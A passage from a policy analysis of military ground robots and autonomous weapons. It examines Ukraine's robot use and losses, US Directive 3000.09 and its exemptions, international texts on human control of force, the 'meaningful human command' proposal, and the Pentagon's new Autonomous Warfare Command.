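Units film their successful attacks but have less reason to publicise the robots that never arrive. A few reports give some idea of these losses. In autumn 2025 a unit sent seven robots to fetch one badly wounded soldier, according to PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War*. Mines, drones and gunfire destroyed six, and the seventh was damaged but completed the 64 km journey. CEPA's *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth* describes roads to the city of Kostyantynivka littered with wrecked supply robots.

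Saving one soldier was worth seven robots, but an army also needs to know how often it usually loses robots. If a robot lasts 50 missions on average, August's missions used up about 500 robots; if it lasts ten, they used up about 2,500. Xen and Creedican write that drones meant for repeated use rarely last more than several missions. The ministry's published totals don't include losses, although it could calculate them if DELTA recorded failed missions as carefully as successful ones.

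Russian claims are no more reliable. Pro-Russian channels say that 28 Ukrainian robots attacked near Lyman on 28 October 2026 and that Russian drones stopped them all. Defence24 reports that 18 supposedly carried anti-tank launchers, two had automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosives. As of 6 November, Ukraine had not confirmed the attack. If it happened as described, it was one of the largest robot assaults so far and it failed completely, so Ukraine would have little reason to announce it.

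The lack of a comparison between robots and crews matters even more than the lack of data on losses. To show that robots save lives, researchers would need to compare casualties per ton delivered, or per wounded soldier evacuated, on similar routes with robots and with crews. Commanders use robots where the danger is greatest, so a simple comparison would make robots look worse than they are. It could also make them look better than they are, because robots carry small loads and may need many trips to replace one truck.

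### Ryan's case and its limits

Ryan thinks Ukraine has created a new kind of fighting, which he calls Robotic Ground Combat. He defines it as using large numbers of ground robots alongside soldiers and conventional equipment in combined-arms attacks. He regards the Vivaldi operation as the first generation, because robots scouted, cleared obstacles, attacked, carried supplies and evacuated the wounded in one offensive. He also thinks the operation showed that attacking armies can still manoeuvre in eastern Ukraine, where drones watch almost everything that moves.

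Ryan's argument doesn't require the robots to be autonomous. Even a remotely driven vehicle that takes ammunition to the front spares soldiers from crossing the most dangerous ground. The supply figures support this part of his case well. They are weaker evidence that robots restored manoeuvre, because the corps' other actions near Lyman may also have helped. Ryan says that robots were joining combined-arms operations without replacing them, and that Western armies need formal methods for working out which lessons apply elsewhere.

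In their 29 September 2026 analysis for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, the retired US Army leaders who want one soldier to run several vehicles, accept that Ukraine has shown the value of giving dangerous work to machines. But according to Military Times, they argue that the record of Ukraine's ground robots doesn't establish that fully autonomous formations are ready for combat, because most of the robots are still remotely operated or have only limited autonomy.

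The two views are compatible, but they lead to different purchases. An army that wants what Ukraine has now needs cheap vehicles, reliable links and many trained operators. Fielding a brigade of robots with few operators requires software that Ukraine hasn't yet demonstrated on this scale. Rowland and Hester want US Army brigades to train with large numbers of autonomous systems at their home bases now, rather than wait for that software, so that soldiers discover the failures there first.

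## Rules on who may authorise force

Most armed ground robots in Ukraine fire only when an operator watching live video decides to. US policy would allow an American robot to do more on its own. The main US rules, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), cover which autonomous weapons the military may build and field and which officials have to approve them. Who approves a particular shot depends mostly on the rules of engagement and commanders' orders.

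The evidence consists of official texts, legal and policy argument, and press reports on documents the Pentagon hasn't released. None of it measures whether a rule has prevented a wrongful attack.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank targets, time the shot and guide the munition, as long as the operator chooses what to attack.

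Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning an operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is looser than requiring that an operator be able to stop every shot. A tank crew can't stop its active protection system from firing at a rocket half a second away, but it can switch the system off after a bad shot, and that may meet the definition.

Developers must design every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must also test it in realistic conditions, train operators in its limits, and give them an interface that makes clear which actions are theirs and which are the machine's.

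Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

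The exemptions cover many of the weapons that armies most want to automate.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Robot whose gunner selects each target | No | Semi-autonomous at most |
| Drone that steers itself into a vehicle its pilot selected | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised system that intercepts missiles aimed at a staffed base or crewed vehicle | No | Local defence against objects in a very fast or very large attack |
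| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking deployed uncrewed vehicles | No | Defends the vehicles against objects |
| Robot that searches an area and fires at soldiers it finds | Yes | Selects human targets itself |

Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment are exempt from senior review too. The defensive exemptions make sense because people have so little time to react, but they mean senior reviewers don't examine a type of supervision that failed with Patriot in 2003.

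The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides by hand. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it doesn't bind the CIA either, although the agency has been actively involved in using armed drones. In urgent cases the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. Human Rights Watch wants these waivers limited and the reviews made transparent.

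### Why nobody has to approve every shot

Before its 2023 revision, the US directive on autonomous weapons neither banned them nor required a human in the loop, though people often assume that US policy does require one. CSIS, a Washington think tank, explained this before the revision in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't appear in the 2023 text either.

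A commander can exercise judgement before an attack by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target, and then activating the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the US standard for human judgement was deliberately flexible, because the right amount depends on the circumstances. That flexibility is reasonable, since a unit with 25 seconds to stop a drone can't follow the procedure that a headquarters uses for a building.

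But this flexibility leaves an inspector little to check. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision, no limit on how many targets one person may approve, and no maximum error rate. A commander who approved a long list of targets in a few seconds each might still claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgement.

Orders can also be stricter than the technology requires. Just Security gives the example of Altius drones, made by the US company Anduril. The drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with each other. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator has to approve each attack. If the drones could attack without that approval, only a rule would keep them semi-autonomous. The directive forbids commanders to use a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously without the approval required for autonomous weapons.

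The Pentagon describes its current practice in stricter terms than the directive does. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, quotes an official as saying in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also said that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The story also reported that the military had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. A new chapter on the future forecasts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter doesn't authorise such systems, but it shows that the Pentagon doesn't regard its present practice as permanent.

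### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so the deadline was 3 September. The press had not reported a new version by early December, but the Pentagon might have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. This section therefore uses the 2023 version, though some of its rules may have changed.

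The memorandum gives few details of what the update should contain. It calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A weapon could meet that definition even if no one approved its shots in advance.

The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. Just Security reports that in February the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had clashed over the use of Anthropic's model in fully autonomous weapons, among other things. If suppliers have less power to impose their own limits, restraint in using these systems depends more on the directive and on commanders.

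Congress may add rules too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a committee vote in July. A law would be harder for a defence secretary to change than a directive.

The existing rules also depend on unfinished work. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The office responsible for the plan had filled three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

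GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI weapons and tools. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the responsible-AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Senior reviewers are supposed to verify that monitoring is in place before the military fields an autonomous weapon. The survey suggests that they can't assume it is, though it doesn't show that anyone broke the directive, because some of the ten projects were at an early stage and some were not weapons.

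### A robot that loses its link

Suppose a gunner watching a ground robot's video approves a shot at a parked military truck. Jamming cuts the link before the shot, but the robot's software can still track the truck and fire. The directive covers only some of the questions this raises.

| Question | What the directive settles | What orders have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| May the robot still fire at the truck? | Yes, if it stays within the limits the commander and gunner intended | Whether the approval survives a lost link, and for how long |
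| May it attack a second truck? | Not as a semi-autonomous weapon, unless the gunner had also selected that truck | Whether the gunner is approving one truck or a group |
| What if the truck drives away? | If the robot can't keep to the intended time and area, it must stop or ask the operator | How far and how long it may follow |
| What if people walk up to the truck? | Commanders and operators must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement | Whether the robot holds fire when it detects anyone new |
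| What does it do afterwards? | No specific rule | Whether it waits, returns or moves to cover |

A robot without a link can't get a decision from its operator, so it has to stop if it can't keep to its limits. But losing the link doesn't in itself end the engagement. The directive lists jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure that designers must prepare for. It also says that reducing failures to an acceptable level doesn't mean "never engaging targets".

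Approval of a group is harder to interpret. The directive accepts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific group but not a model of tank in general. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a formation that aircraft had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The text doesn't make clear whether the drones may find and attack them one by one, and a tank from another unit could easily be among those they find.

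A time limit on the approval would remove much of this risk. If the truck drives off at 5 m/s, it could be anywhere within 300 m after one minute, an area of about 0.28 km², and anywhere within 3 km after ten minutes, an area of about 28 km². With two similar civilian trucks per square kilometre, the smaller area would contain, on average, fewer than one truck that the robot might mistake for its target, and the larger area about 57. The area grows with the square of the time, so an approval that lasts ten times as long exposes the robot to a hundred times as many trucks it might hit by mistake.

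The simplest order would be for the robot to hold fire whenever it loses its link to the operator, but the enemy could then protect its trucks with jammers. A commander might accept that drawback near a village but not in an empty field, which is a good reason to let commanders decide in their orders. The danger is that nobody writes the order and the robot follows its manufacturer's default.

### British policy and the international texts

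Other governments have chosen similarly flexible wording. In a 2022 policy on military AI, Britain's Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but accepts that people can be involved by setting a weapon's limits beforehand. In practice, this is close to the American position.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues' West Point study. The declaration isn't legally binding, but it urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits, judge each situation in context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

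The United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on inhumane weapons, could in principle produce binding rules. A group of government experts has been working on the subject under a mandate from 2016. A 2023 UN peace agenda called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security judged in mid-2026 that the talks had made modest progress but had not met their main goals, partly because governments disagree about which weapons they are discussing. The experts' work was due to go to a review conference in late 2026.

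| Text | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Binds the Defense Department, with waivers | Weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| British policy, 2022 | Government policy | "Context-appropriate human involvement" |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | None | Training that helps people avoid automation bias |
| UN experts' draft, May 2025 | None while a draft | Measures against automation bias "as much as possible" |

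The UN experts have also moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Governments may find it easier to agree on the new phrase because each can decide what its context requires, but that freedom would also make it harder to show that a government had broken the rule.

The language on automation bias is useful and more specific. The UN draft calls on states to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias, and a state can't detect it without testing its own operators. The declaration relies on training to address the bias, although the West Point study couldn't show that training was why cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians. The US directive doesn't mention automation bias, though its requirements for clear displays and for training in a system's limits address some of the causes.

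### For and against a mandatory rule

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic want a new treaty and national laws that prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Human Rights Watch has argued since 2012 that a machine can't make the judgements the law of war requires, such as whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible when it kills unlawfully. It also argues that a binding rule would protect against waivers and changes of policy. The orders for a new version of Directive 3000.09 lend some support to that last argument, since a president can have the American rules rewritten in 90 days.

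Kahn and colleagues cite warnings that software could turn operators from active decision-makers into passive recipients of its output, which might erode the judgement that the law depends on. To address this concern, a treaty would have to guarantee the people who approve force enough time and information, as well as require their approval.

The Pentagon's main counterargument is speed. According to NDTV, the Pentagon warns in its revised doctrine that fast-moving warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The White House says competitors already use such technology with little regard for human oversight. If that is true, a rule that only careful countries obeyed could put their soldiers at a disadvantage. The Pentagon also concedes in the doctrine that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas".

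The speed argument is very strong for intercepting missiles, where a person may have no time to make a useful decision. It is much weaker for a robot searching a town for enemy soldiers, because the robot rarely has to respond within half a second and is far more likely to meet civilians. Defending against missiles and drones rarely requires a machine to select human targets. A treaty could therefore exempt defence against objects, much as the US directive does, and still require a person to approve attacks on people. That would not satisfy a government that expects to need fully autonomous attacks, but it would allow autonomy where the argument for it is best supported.

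### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that meaningful human control is not the right goal. They define such control as direct oversight by a person with enough awareness and time to intervene. They argue that jamming can make this oversight impossible in war, and that waiting for a person wastes the speed that makes autonomy worth having.

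Under a proposal called meaningful human command, people would command machines in roughly the way officers command subordinates. Western armies use an approach called mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. A machine would likewise act on its own within the commander's intent. The philosopher Kate Devitt had earlier used the term, in 2023, for a more detailed kind of instruction, inspired by the directives that patients write in advance about their medical care. Her version would specify which actions a machine may take in a range of situations.

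Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional robot that evacuates casualties. As an invented example, suppose a platoon commander orders such a robot to fetch a wounded soldier from a treeline and bring him to an aid post within 40 minutes, staying out of a nearby village. Jamming cuts the link, and then a crater blocks the track. Under direct control, the robot would have to wait while the soldier bled, but under command it could take another track that avoids the village, as the commander would surely want.

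Suppose a commander sends a robot to evacuate a wounded soldier. At the treeline it finds two wounded soldiers but has room for only one, and the commander's order doesn't cover this. A medic who had served with the platoon would probably know what the commander would say, or could at least judge which soldier could wait. The robot could follow a fallback rule, such as taking the soldier it was sent for, but that might leave the more seriously wounded one to die. Delegating a mission can therefore mean delegating a choice about who lives, even when the robot is unarmed.

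Hepworth and colleagues' assessment shows this weakness. Drawing on earlier research, they rate how well six principles of mission command apply to machines. They find that only risk acceptance clearly applies. Shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply only in some contexts, and mutual trust doesn't apply at all. They write that a commander can have confidence in a robot, but the robot can't return it. The comparison with a human subordinate is therefore weakest on trust and understanding, which are largely why armies delegate to junior leaders.

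Control and command also differ less than the proposal suggests. A commander could set a robot's intent and limits and still be able to stop it whenever the link works. Under Hepworth and colleagues' definition, control doesn't require anyone to steer the machine. The two approaches differ mainly when the link fails or events move too fast. The US directive leaves what a robot may do in those cases to orders.

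They argue that someone is always answerable, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody decided anything, but it doesn't settle how much blame is fair. A commander who set sensible limits and then lost contact may be responsible for sending the robot without being to blame for a death that no one could have foreseen.

### Whether limits set beforehand are enough

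Soldiers already make many lethal decisions before they can know the result. They cannot recall an artillery shell in flight, for example. The directive treats "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if procedures maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on. An autonomous robot could lengthen the gap between decision and effect from seconds to hours.

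Deciding in the moment is better than relying on limits set in advance only if the person has learned something since setting them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 decided at the last minute, but knew little beyond what their display showed. Weeks earlier, with time to think, staff could have narrowed the software's criteria for identifying a hostile missile, which might have saved the aircraft.

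Near Kharkiv in July 2025, two Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robots and drones. A commander could have ordered a robot in advance not to fire on anyone surrendering, but the order would have worked only if the robot's software could recognise a surrender. Limits set in advance can therefore replace a later decision when the commander can foresee what would change that decision and the machine can reliably detect it. An enemy radar in open desert may meet both conditions, while a house in a town usually meets neither.

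Researchers could test this by asking commanders to write limits for a simulated robot, changing the situation after it sets off, and asking the same commanders what they would now want it to do. The share of cases in which the robot did something else would give armies a first estimate of what they lose by deciding in advance.

### The new commands for autonomous warfare

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would build and provide autonomous systems for the whole US military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A team called Project Agincourt, whose leaders report directly to Hegseth, has until 1 October 2027 to get the command working. The president can create the command under existing law, but some of the budget and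 purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, according to an internal memo of 30 November, the command's approved mission is to work with industry and the armed forces to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems. The mission statement includes nothing about who may approve an attack. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October letter in which the project's leaders wrote that the existing combatant commanders, who run operations in each region, must be able to use the systems in combat and choose their own mix. Under this plan, the new command would supply the weapons and the regional commanders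 would decide how to use them.

Each service will set up a component of the new command, Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Army's order for its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, as National Law Review summarises it, covers units, careers, purchasing and faster fielding, but not authority to fire.

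Directive 3000.09 already divides responsibility similarly. Combatant commanders must use each weapon as its designers intended and as officials approved it. The service secretaries and the head of US Special Operations Command are responsible for design, testing, training and legal review, and for submitting weapons for senior review. The 2023 text doesn't mention Autonomous Warfare Command, so if the command receives the "service-like authorities" that Hegseth wants, the Pentagon will have to decide which of those duties to transfer to it.

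The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would create a similar command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. The testing authority may be the most sensitive issue, because the organisation under pressure to field robots quickly would also help judge whether they were ready. The directive gives the Pentagon's separate testing office a role in checking that work, and the senior reviewers would still have to approve any weapon that isn't exempt.
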